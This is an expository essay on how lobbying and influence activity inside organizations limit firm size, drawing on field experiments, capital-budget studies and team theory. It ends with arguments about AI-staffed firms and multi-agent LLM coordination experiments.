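Governments can also limit their own discretion. Milgrom and Roberts draw on a history by Nathan Rosenberg and L. E. Birdzell, who attribute Western Europe's rise to wealth partly to a legal system designed to give predictable decisions and a change from arbitrary seizure of property to regular taxation. A merchant whose cargo the king may seize at any time has a reason to spend money on friends at court. If he instead owes a fixed tax, those friends are worth much less to him, and he can plan his next voyage. Milgrom and Roberts also cite work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on the economic gains that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the crown.

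Not all of these gains come from reduced influence activity. Limiting a king's power to seize cargoes also stops him from seizing them on his own initiative, so traders will invest more even if nobody had been lobbying him. Milgrom and Roberts's broader category, the costs of centralized authority, covers both effects, and the historical record doesn't separate them. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that some limits inside companies, such as union contracts that govern layoffs and job assignments, may work the same way.

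People will also try to influence the choice of rules, though. A rule applies to many cases, so more may depend on it than on any single decision. Professors who can no longer plead with the center for a grant can still argue over the formula that determines what each school pays in.

Milgrom and Roberts propose setting rules long before anyone knows whom they will favor. Suppose a new investment formula would give 8 more to whichever of two divisions turns out to be growing and 5 less to the other. If the heads of the pump and valve divisions each think they have an even chance of being the one that grows, each expects to gain 1.5, and both will agree to the formula. Once they know that pumps are growing, the valve head would give up to 5 to block it.

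This works only if the rules are hard to change later. Otherwise the valve head can wait until he knows how the formula affects him and then lobby for a different one. Milgrom and Roberts therefore conclude that changing a constitution must be slow and difficult or require the consent of nearly everyone affected. A company that follows this advice will sometimes have to keep a bad rule for years. If nearly everyone must consent, a small group can also block a useful change until the others pay for its agreement, which brings back the bargaining costs that central authority was supposed to avoid.

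## What measurements inside organizations show

A company that refuses to hear lobbying from its employees, or promotes by seniority, makes worse decisions as a result. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much influence activity it prevents, which is hard to measure. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* that people try to hide what they do to please a boss, because others may think badly of them for it. Even when an observer sees it, the motive is unclear. An employee who makes her supervisor's tea may want a good rating or may just be friendly. To learn how influence activity affects people's work, a researcher also has to find employees who differ only in their reasons for engaging in it.

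Company records rarely offer such a comparison. If the head of the pump division plays golf with the chief executive and gets more money to invest than the head of the valve division, the accounts won't show why. He may have lobbied her on the golf course, or she may have done him a favor he never asked for. But he may also be the better manager, which could be why she likes his company. Or she may know him well enough to tell when he is exaggerating, and so trust his forecasts more.

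### Two supervisors, only one of whom counts

De Janvry and colleagues avoided these problems with a field experiment, which they describe as the first rigorous test of influence activities in the workplace. They studied a Chinese program that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year for two-year jobs as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most hope for a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 percent get one in the provinces covered by the study.

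Each graduate gets work from two supervisors of the same rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. Only one of them evaluates her, and she needs a satisfactory evaluation to get the permanent post. She therefore has a strong reason to please that supervisor, whether by working harder on the tasks he assigns or by making his tea and collecting his children from school.

In 2017 two provincial governments let the researchers change this system for all 3,785 graduates the governments employed, in 788 townships. The researchers randomly chose which of each graduate's two supervisors would have their opinion counted. They told two thirds of the graduates at the start which supervisor it was, and told the rest only that either was equally likely and that they would find out at the end. They never told the supervisors. Because the choice was random, the chosen supervisors should have been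 no more generous on average than the others. If they gave higher ratings only when the graduates knew who had been chosen, the graduates' behavior was probably the reason.

Hiding which supervisor will evaluate a graduate changes which work is worth her time. Suppose an hour on a task that only the party leader sees raises his rating of her by 1, and an hour on work that both supervisors see raises each rating by 0.8. If she knows that the party leader will evaluate her, his task raises her evaluation more. If each supervisor is equally likely to evaluate her, the expected gain from his task falls to 0.5, while the gain from the shared work is still 0.8. The government can therefore discourage flattery just by keeping the evaluator's identity secret for a year, without having to promise to ignore flattery, which people might not believe.

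Nine months later, both supervisors rated each graduate on a scale from 1 to 7. When graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, the evaluator rated them 0.31 points higher than the other supervisor did, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). When they didn't know, the evaluator rated them 0.10 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

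Concealment also seems to have improved the graduates' work:

| | Average, all graduates | Change when the evaluator was concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by colleagues (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who didn't count | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator | 5.19 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Monthly pay, yuan | 2,104 | +49 |
| Monthly pay of nurses, yuan | 1,852 | +116 (borderline) |

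The colleagues' ratings are useful because the graduates had little reason to impress their colleagues. The government had told them that only the evaluator's opinion would count, and most didn't expect anyone to ask their colleagues. The improvement was about as large as the difference in ratings between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The colleagues rated generously, and on average 71 percent of them placed the graduate they were rating in the top tenth of the organization. That makes the level of the ratings hard to trust, but it doesn't explain why they were higher in one group than in the other.

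Pay is a more objective measure. Comparable graduates in the same county receive the same basic pay, so the differences come from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. Nurses earn about 20 yuan for each extra night shift, so a difference of 116 yuan a month equals nearly six extra shifts. But the sample included only 193 nurses, and the figures are compatible with anything from no extra shifts to almost twelve.

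### Other explanations for the gap

The gap does not seem to arise because supervisors who learned they were the evaluator took more interest in the graduate and came to think better of her. About two thirds of the supervisors in the revealed group said they had not known their role until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same for them as for those who had known. The evaluators also did not report assigning more tasks than the other supervisors or knowing the graduate's work better.

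The graduates who didn't know their evaluator also got better ratings from colleagues and higher bonuses. Flattering both supervisors would explain only the supervisors' ratings. De Janvry and colleagues had asked every graduate beforehand which supervisor they would prefer as evaluator. Concealment still helped when compared only with graduates who had got their choice, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on others in the revealed group giving up because they had drawn a supervisor who disliked them. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed posts, but the rates were similar in both groups.

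Another result separates lobbying from favoritism, which is hardly ever possible with company records. Evaluators from the same county as the graduate rated her 0.19 points higher, but only when she knew who was evaluating her. They knew where she came from in both cases, so if they had simply preferred people from home, they would have favored her either way. A shared home county seems mainly to have made it easier for her to win them over.

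### How much of the effort was wasted

Much of the influence activity was useful work. Graduates who knew who their evaluator was were about 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they improved more in the areas he cared about. The evidence of flattery is weaker. Asked what had been hardest about the job, about 15 percent of graduates named their personal relationship with a supervisor, and hiding the evaluator's identity reduced that share by 3 percentage points. De Janvry and colleagues call this suggestive and take no strong position on how common flattery was.

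This makes the gain in performance harder to interpret than the gap in ratings. In the model, a graduate divides a fixed amount of time among shared work, tasks for one supervisor and flattery, and everything except flattery counts equally as output. Moving an hour from the evaluating supervisor's tasks to shared work therefore does not raise output. Output can rise only if flattery falls, and flattery was the hardest of the three to measure. Colleagues probably see more of the shared work, so their ratings might have risen even if graduates had only switched from one useful task to another. The higher bonuses are only partial evidence that output rose, because they reward a few things that are easy to count. The experiment shows convincingly that people redirect their effort towards whoever judges them, but how much the townships lost as a result is less certain.

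The graduates may also have gained little. Those whom the evaluator rated one point higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to get a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating made no detectable difference. On that estimate, an extra 0.31 points would raise the chance by only about 2 percentage points. People may still think the effort worthwhile when a career depends on it, especially if they believe everyone else is doing the same.

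Concealment takes few resources, but it needs at least two people who can judge the same work about equally well. If one supervisor knows much more about the work than the other, choosing between them at random wastes some of that knowledge. Concealment would not work with the heads of the pump and valve divisions, since both know who the chief executive is.

### Friends of the chief executive

Most of the evidence about budgets comes from existing records rather than randomized experiments. Personal judgment matters a good deal in these decisions. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2011) surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs about how their firms allocate capital. According to *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011), the survey found that the chief executive's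 opinion of a division manager was the second most important factor, after a project's net present value (what its future returns are worth today minus its cost).

In Scharfstein and Stein's model in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, division managers increase their bargaining power through rent-seeking, and the chief executive has to give them something. Because she herself works for outside investors, she may give them larger investment budgets where an owner would have paid them higher wages. As a result, strong divisions end up subsidizing weak ones.

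Wulf (2009), in *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, models a headquarters that chooses between two kinds of information. Managers can distort their private reports to headquarters. Public information, such as the sales of other firms in the industry, is safe from this distortion but is a rough guide to what one division should invest. Headquarters has to decide whether a more accurate private report is worth what it must give up to get one. The model shows how influence can skew budgets but does not by itself measure how often this happens. It also suggests a harmless reason for favoring a friend. If the chief executive can get the truth from an old colleague more easily than from a stranger, she will rely on him more and may invest more in his division.

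Duchin and Sosyura tried to find out which kind of reason dominates. They identified the managers of 888 divisions at 224 large American companies between 2000 and 2008. They counted a manager as connected to the chief executive if the two had worked together at another firm or served on the same board, had degrees from the same university, or belonged to the same nonprofit organization, such as a club or a charity. About 16 percent of managers had a tie through earlier work, 5 percent through a university and 4 percent through a nonprofit.

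In the final version of their study, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) report that a connected manager received 9.2 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year, than an unconnected manager whose division was similar in size, performance and apparent opportunities. Formal standing, such as seniority or a seat on the board, had no significant effect.

Chief executives might appoint their friends to divisions that were going to get more money anyway. To check this, Duchin and Sosyura looked at what happened when the chief executive changed. Suppose the head of the pump division went to the same university as the old chief executive but has no tie to the new one. He runs the same division and is as able as before, so a fall in his budget relative to others would suggest that the tie had mattered. They found that extra money given after appointment explained about twice as much of connected managers'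 advantage as appointment to capital-rich divisions did.

This comparison accounts for lasting differences in ability, but a new chief executive also brings new knowledge and plans. If she comes from a pump company, she may invest more in pumps because she understands the business, and her former colleague may be running the pump division for the same reason. This could explain part of the effect, since ties through earlier work were by far the most common. However, Duchin and Sosyura found the same pattern separately for ties through universities and nonprofit organizations, where this explanation is less plausible.

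Whether the extra money was well spent depended on the company. Duchin and Sosyura counted investment as efficient when it went to divisions in industries where the stock market valued comparable firms highly relative to their assets. At firms with weak governance, such as those where managers and large institutions owned few shares, connections were associated with less efficient investment and a lower market value, as one would expect from favoritism. At firms whose earnings analysts found hard to forecast, connections were associated with more efficient investment and a higher value. This supports the idea that connections carry information, although analysts' errors reflect what outsiders don't know about a firm, and its chief executive may know a good deal more.

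Managers' ability may matter as well as their ties to the chief executive. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023) built a measure of division managers' ability at companies in the broader S&P 1,500 index. More able managers received substantially more capital, especially at well-governed firms, and the extra allocation increased the firm's value. Duchin and Sosyura had tried to allow for ability with indirect measures, such as test scores at a manager's college, which probably miss much of it. Both results can be true, since a chief executive may give more capital to able managers and also to managers she knows.

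The same doubt applies to careers. *Protecting Your Friends* finds that connections to the chief executive strongly affect whether division managers leave and whether they are promoted. Chief executives may judge their friends too kindly, or they may work better with them, and the evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

Xuan (2009), in *Empire-Building or Bridge-Building?*, studied how new chief executives' earlier careers affected the way they divided capital. The results suggest that those who had specialized in certain parts of the company used the budget to win the cooperation of powerful managers in divisions where they had no earlier ties. This finding and the one on friends can both hold because they concern different kinds of ties. Duchin and Sosyura counted ties through schools, charities and other employers, while Xuan looked at where in the company the chief executive had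 worked. A chief executive could favor an old classmate and still need to placate a division that regards her as an outsider. That division's manager gets money even if he hasn't lobbied for it, because she knows he could make trouble.

None of these budget studies observed lobbying. They show that more money goes to division heads with connections and power, which could happen because influence works or because the chief executive favors them on her own initiative. In China, the researchers could separate the two explanations by not telling graduates who would evaluate them. That method wouldn't work for budgets, because division heads know who the chief executive is.

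### Money that nobody had planned for

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) examines the process more directly, using the internal accounts of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. The accounts cover 2002 to 2006 and include planned and actual investment for 20 business units. The paper also uses descriptions of how the company made its decisions.

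The company's unit heads presented their ideas in January, and two rounds of negotiation with division heads and the executive board followed before the board approved the budgets in October or November. Even then, a unit needed further approval for any large project. It had to calculate the project's net present value using a spreadsheet and discount rates that headquarters supplied. The value had to be positive, but the board also considered the reputation of the manager behind the project and how well the project fitted the company's strategy, so the formula limited the board's discretion without removing it.

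Glaser and colleagues used six indexes to measure how powerful or well connected the 43 unit heads were. One combined years at the company, years in senior jobs, and time spent in the same unit as someone who later joined the executive board. Another measured how much a manager resembled the chief executive in language, country of residence, university and field of study. A third was the average of those two. The other three came from a survey about things like lunches with the division head and visits to headquarters to say hello. Only 20 of the 43 unit heads answered it.

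By these measures, power had no detectable effect on planned budgets. Units with better prospects got more, as they should. But almost every unit asked for too much. Units invested less than their approved budgets 83 percent of the time.

The padding became useful when unexpected cash arrived. In six quarters, headquarters received an average of €938 million a quarter from selling its stakes in other companies. The unit heads had no say in these sales and had not planned for the money. But a unit with an unspent budget could ask to use it, and managers told the researchers that approval was easier to get at such times. Average investment rose by about 41 percent compared with an ordinary quarter.

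The increase was much larger in units whose heads had more power. When power was measured by the index of careers at the company, a unit whose head ranked at the 25th percentile increased its investment by 2 percent, while one whose head ranked at the 75th increased it by 39 percent. The other five indexes gave similar or larger differences.

The contrast between the two stages fits Milgrom and Roberts's account well. The same managers' connections gave them no measurable advantage under a slow, structured procedure, but a large one once the board had to decide quickly about money that no plan covered. Evidence from one company can't prove a general rule, but comparing stages within it holds constant most of what differs between companies.

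Glaser and colleagues tested whether power reflected ability. If it did, powerful managers should also have received larger planned budgets, and their units should have grown faster, but neither happened. The result also held after they controlled for degrees from elite universities and directorships at other companies, which are rough signs of talent.

The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds evidence against the explanation that the board gave more to managers it knew because it could trust what they said about their projects. The more powerful managers invested too much, and their units later performed worse and were less productive. One would expect the opposite if connections had helped the board find the best projects. This explanation was harder to dismiss in the 2010 version.

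A fall in a unit's performance doesn't quite prove that the money was wasted, however. Suppose a unit earns 20 percent on its existing assets and invests the new money at 12 percent. Its average return falls, but the company has still done well if the next best unit could have earned only 8 percent. To show waste directly, researchers would have to compare the projects that got the money with those that didn't.

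Power can also improve allocation. *Looking Inside a Conglomerate* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2009), an earlier version of the study, describes work by Martijn Cremers, Rocco Huang and Sautner on a banking group. Power there meant a disproportionate share of the group's votes, and it led to more efficient allocation by overcoming gaps in information. But a vote is a formal right that everybody can see, and it may work differently from a friendship with the boss.

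### The total cost and the size of firms

When influence redirects money, the company's loss depends on the difference between what the money earns and what it would have earned elsewhere. If the $5.3 million a year that went to a connected manager's division earned 8 percent there and would have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the company lost about $106,000 a year on each year's allocation. If the connected manager had the better project, the company lost nothing on the investment. None of the studies reports the return on the project that didn't get the money, so the typical loss is unknown.

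The time people spend on influence may well be a larger loss. Glaser and colleagues cite the economist Michael Jensen, who wrote that budgeting often takes up six months of management time in negotiation, planning and setting targets. But a company needs some of that time for planning, and it is hard to tell time spent explaining a project from time spent selling it. The Chinese experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing two groups, one of which had less reason to please its supervisors. Both groups still had some reason to do so, however, and the comparison leaves out any effort that continued in both.

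Losses from defensive rules are even harder to see, because an effective rule prevents the lobbying that researchers could count. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* reports that firms use inflated hurdle rates to correct for managers' misleading claims, tie managers' pay to the performance of the whole firm and rely on information that is easy to verify. It also finds that, on average, about 40 percent of capital spending needs no explicit approval from headquarters. A firm with all these arrangements might show little influence activity and still bear large influence costs, because good projects failed to clear the higher hurdle. The conglomerate's planned budgets may be an example, since power didn't distort them but the company spent most of every year preparing them.

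Researchers therefore still don't know how far influence limits the size of firms, the question Milgrom and Roberts set out to answer. Graham and colleagues found that chief executives are more likely to delegate decisions when a firm is large or complex. A boss who wanted to escape lobbying would do that, but so would Coase's overstretched entrepreneur, even if nobody lobbied him. Researchers often find that the stock market values diversified firms below comparable focused ones, but this has several explanations, including that struggling firms may be the ones that diversify. To separate influence from overload, researchers would need to follow firms as they grow and measure both how many decisions reach the top and how much effort people put into swaying each one. If influence limits growth, that effort should rise faster than the size of the firm, even where the boss has enough deputies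 to handle the work.

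## What a shared goal removes and what it leaves

A company whose members all wanted the same thing would have no lobbying. If it still stopped growing at some size, the cause would have to be something else, such as the overload that Coase described. No human company comes close to that degree of agreement, but several writers on artificial intelligence think a company staffed by copies of one AI system would.

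### The case for firms without politics

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) made an early version of the argument about emulations, which are computer programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An owner could save an emulation, test its loyalty at length and then run as many copies as the work required, all starting with the same motives. A copy that spent years in the pump division might come to care too much about pumps, as people do. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the same saved state. He calls a group of emulations that would accept this a superorganism, and he thought a superorganism could staff an entire bureaucracy, army and police force without ever drifting from its original aims.

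Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies a similar idea to firms. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual work that people do. Dai imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the costs that come from differences in values, including the costs of monitoring people and of bargaining with people who hide what they know. Companies now stop growing when these costs outweigh the advantages of size, so he expects AGI-staffed companies to grow much larger. Looking only at efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

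In the comments on his post, Dai explained that copies with the same values can ask each other for information and expect an honest answer. A reader pointed out that Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that the modules of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system. The system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

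Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies would share his goals. They would also exchange knowledge directly, in the numerical form that AI models use internally, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. He is 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He doesn't expect a single firm to take over the economy, because a very large firm's plans can drift from what customers want, and only market profits and losses correct them. He also expects a sharper conflict of interest between the AIs that run the firm, which would know everything about it, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

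In Powell's model, the disagreement between such copies, Δ, would be zero, so they would put no effort into influence. The chief executive of the pump and valve company could then listen to everybody. She would not need a closed-door policy, a seniority rule, or a promise to ignore anyone's salesmanship. She could also buy a rival and intervene only where that helped, since nobody there would gain by talking her into a bad intervention.

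A shared goal leaves one of the four costs that Milgrom and Roberts attributed to central authority. A boss with poor judgment will still intervene too often, and a firm that makes 30,000 copies of her will copy her poor judgment too.

Shared values are not quite enough to make Δ zero, because the decisions people want also depend on their beliefs. Radner's (2018) dictionary entry on the economic theory of teams defines a team as decision makers with common interests and common beliefs. Suppose two copies both want the highest profit for the company, but one has spent a year on pump sales and the other on valve sales. They may draw different conclusions from the same customer survey. Each would then have a reason to slant the survey to help the company.

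### Two units that want the same thing

Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams in the 1950s and developed it with Roy Radner. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow 1982) states the general problem. Several agents each make certain decisions and know some of the relevant facts, but they don't all know the same things. The team must choose in advance a rule for how each agent acts on what it learns, to maximize the team's expected result. The theory ignores motivation. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) explains that a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest.

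Suppose two AI agents run the pump and valve units. Each observes a condition in its own market, θ₁ for pumps and θ₂ for valves. The two conditions are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents choose actions a₁ and a₂, and both want to minimize the same loss:

(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)².

The first two terms are the losses from actions that don't suit the local market, and the third is the loss from actions that don't match each other. The pipe fittings in Alonso and colleagues' model had a similar structure, but there each division head gave extra weight to his own profit. *Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011) also uses squared losses, and notes that such losses approximate any smooth loss over small distances.

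If the agents tell each other what they see, the best actions satisfy 2a₁ − a₂ = θ₁ and 2a₂ − a₁ = θ₂, which gives

a₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 and a₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3.

Each of the three gaps is then a third of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂, so the loss is (θ₁ − θ₂)²/3. The average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 2, so the expected loss is 2/3. Some loss remains because the two markets differ and the units have to compromise.

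If the agents can't communicate, the pump agent's best guess is that the valve agent will choose 0. It therefore minimizes (a₁ − θ₁)² + a₁² by setting a₁ to θ₁/2, and the valve agent does the same with θ₂. The two local losses average 1/4 each and the mismatch averages 1/2, for a total of 1.

The extra 1/3 is a coordination cost, meaning a loss that missing, late or misunderstood information causes even when all parties want the same thing. None of it comes from lying, because both agents care equally about the total loss and exaggerating would raise it. Suppose θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0. If both agents report honestly, they choose 2/3 and 1/3, and the loss is 1/3. If the pump agent instead claims that θ₁ is 2, the valve agent will choose 2/3. The pump agent's best reply is then 5/6, and the loss rises to 1/2.

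The table also includes a case where the two units are separate companies, and each bears its own local loss and half the mismatch. Each company then adapts too much to its own market, setting its decision at two thirds of its local condition when it should be half.

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Separate companies, no messages | 1.11 |
| Shared goal, no messages | 1.00 |
| Shared goal, one agent informs the other | 0.83 |
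| Shared goal, both inform each other | 0.67 |

In this example, sharing a goal reduces the loss by only 0.11, while sharing information reduces it by another 0.33. But the benefit of sharing information partly depends on the shared goal, because separate companies would have a reason to exaggerate to each other. Each message is worth 1/6 to the team. If writing and interpreting a message takes more than that, the agents do better to stay silent, and the whole loss from poor coordination remains.

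A shared goal also makes people more willing to explain themselves. In the model of Calvó-Armengol and colleagues, self-interested agents can't lie, but they choose how much effort to put into speaking and listening. They put too little into both, because each ignores the benefit to the others. When there are more than two agents, the shortfall is larger for speaking, because a listener can use what it hears directly, while a speaker benefits only if others act on what it says. Agents with a shared goal would count the benefits to others in full.

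Even a team without politics may need rigid rules. In Arrow's example, each manager controls the supply of one part, and only he knows how many he has. The finished product needs one of each part, and parts not used in it can be sold separately for less. A manager who knew all the supplies would send exactly as many parts as the scarcest supply allowed. Arrow proves that without this knowledge, the best rule is for each manager to send everything he has up to a fixed ceiling, the same for all managers, and sell the rest.

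Suppose there are two parts, each supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a part sold separately brings a quarter of the value of the finished product. The best ceiling is then 50. Compared with selling every part separately, this ceiling gains the value of about 10.4 finished products on average, while full information would gain about 16.7. The ceiling exists only because each manager knows just one supply, and these managers don't lobby to have their parts used. An outsider might still mistake it for a defense against lobbying, so rigid rules in a real company are weak evidence that it suffers from influence costs.

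### Plans too large to explain

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarizing the post for his newsletter, raised a similar point with Dai. When Shah worked in large companies, his goals didn't differ from the company's, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand. He suggested that working without understanding the full plan might be most efficient even for perfectly loyal agents, because explaining it to each of them could take more effort than it was worth, and because different agents would be good at different things.

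The economist Robin Hanson had earlier criticized Shulman's paper on broader grounds, writing in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He didn't say there what else coordination depends on, and Dai later reported asking him without getting an answer. Communication is one possible factor, since the agents in the two-unit example have identical values and still lose 1/3 when they can't talk.

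Hanson explained why it is hard to keep values the same. The parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting these changes could be expensive. Shulman would prevent them by resetting every copy. But a copy that had learned a lot about pumps would lose that knowledge unless its owner saved a new version, and that version may be hard to merge with one that had learned about valves. A firm that ran only one version would have to pick the one that was best on average, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson expected emulations that share values to form somewhat larger organizations than people do, but nothing on the scale of a civilization.

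Dai accepted part of this for emulations, which are copies of particular people with particular talents. An employer who chose the best person to copy for each job would end up with a workforce with many people's values. He thought copies of an AGI could specialize and probably still keep the same values. If he is wrong, disagreement returns and leads to lobbying again. Shah's objection, by contrast, applies even if the copies never disagree.

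Dai's answer to Shah was that a large company does not have to explain its whole plan to anyone. He took the idea from a puzzle in Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, which compares a dozen separate firms with a single firm that has the same dozen units as divisions. The divisions keep the same accounts and the same incentives for their managers, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would be worthwhile. Hanson asked why the single firm should do any worse. He suspected that chief executives could run a firm this way but refuse to, partly because a chief executive with little to do would struggle to justify higher pay than the division managers get.

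Milgrom and Roberts give a different reason, that division managers start lobbying as soon as somebody has the power to step in. Neither reason applies to a firm of loyal AIs. Dai concluded that the single firm could always do at least as well as the separate ones, and better where divisions now charge each other more than cost.

Shah replied that the company would no longer see which of its units could survive against outside competitors, though he guessed that this loss was small. Dai suggested keeping separate profit and loss accounts for each division. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies significantly more than the problems he had raised. Dai still had some doubts because of Hanson's remark about value matching.

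The two-unit example shows how far Dai's answer goes. Multiply the mismatch term by a weight w, which measures how much the two units affect each other. The cost of not communicating is then

2w² / ((1 + w)(1 + 2w)).

This is about 0.015 when w is 0.1, 1/3 when w is 1 and about 0.87 when w is 10. Units that hardly affect each other lose almost nothing by working apart, as Dai says, but a company also gains little by combining them. Combining units that affect each other strongly brings larger gains, but these units also lose the most if they can't explain themselves to each other. Dai's answer is therefore a good argument that size wouldn't harm a firm of loyal AIs, but a less convincing argument that size would bring large benefits without much communication.

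Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, offer Dai some further support. They study a team that runs many processes, such as factories that share one supply of steel. One manager who knows the conditions in every factory allocates the steel, and each factory manager makes local decisions knowing only his own conditions. They show that when the team is large, telling the factory managers about each other's conditions adds approximately nothing to average output. This requires the factories' conditions to be independent of one another and to follow the same probability distribution. A recession that hit all the factories at once would violate the first requirement. The result also assumes that the manager allocating the steel knows every factory's conditions, and people have disputed for about a century whether that is possible.

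### Whether the center can know enough

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well. Much of the knowledge that matters is about particular places and moments, such as which truck is about to drive home half empty. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and no single mind could take it all in. Hayek was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets efficiently.

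*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens both of Hayek's points. AI can turn a growing share of local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and send, and it can process far more of that data at once than a person can. The paper therefore predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

Their model asks who should own assets such as the cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if she quarrels with headquarters, so she puts more effort into learning what the neighborhood likes. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can make them work together. When nobody except the manager can have the local knowledge, the model favors local ownership. When she can pass it on, central ownership is better if

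m > 1 + 3s,

where m is the number of times more an investment is worth when headquarters directs both of two cafés together, and s is the share of its value that a manager could realize alone. If s is 0.2, central ownership is better once m exceeds 1.6, and it may be better below that too.

With N cafés and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

m > (N/K) × (1 + s × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

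For ten cafés and the same s, m has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Greater processing capacity alone therefore favors central ownership.

Local ownership helps in this model because it motivates the manager. An AI that already shared headquarters' goal would not need that motivation, so the case for local ownership would disappear. Local decisions could still be better, but only where information is hard to send or process.

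Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retailers that centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system run from headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. These systems probably reduced influence costs as well as coordination costs. A sales figure sent straight from the till is harder to slant than a store manager's report, so the manager has less scope to influence headquarters.

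The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider this rise consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show how much of it came from information technology.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local even if AI made all of them. Signals take time to travel, so trading programs run close to the exchange and a Mars rover has to act without waiting for Earth. Some situations are too rare to leave much data. No plan covers everything, so a local agent may need the authority to deal with unforeseen events. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They may be right, but forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Dai noted that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets on the basis of theory alone,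 and he called this a cautionary tale for his own argument.

### AI agents with a common task

Experiments on teams of AI agents can measure coordination costs fairly directly, because the experimenter can give every agent the same task and no private stake in the answer. One such test is the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in social psychology in 1985. The facts that everybody knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that only individual members know.

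Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason the tunnel to East Town is blocked. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

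Nobody told the agents that their information differed. They discussed the problem over several rounds and then chose. For comparison, the experimenters gave single agents all the facts at the start. They also tried three of the tasks on groups of people.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
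| GPT-4.1 agents, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and a little under a third for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The agents could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they didn't consider what the others might know and hadn't said, so they agreed too early based on the facts they shared. Larger groups did worse. Models that were better at the tasks alone were not reliably better at them together.

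Human groups make the same mistake. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everybody knows than on facts only one member knows. Agents may have learned the habit from human writing, though the paper's experiments don't test this.

These failures are worse than anything the theory of teams would predict, because the theory assumes that a team follows the best possible rules. Having each agent start by listing everything it knows would have solved most of the problem. An AI agent can send a few sentences almost effortlessly, so the agents could have coordinated with very little effort. They lost about 50 percentage points of accuracy because they communicated badly. Li and colleagues found that a simple set of rules for the discussion improved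 the results substantially across model families.

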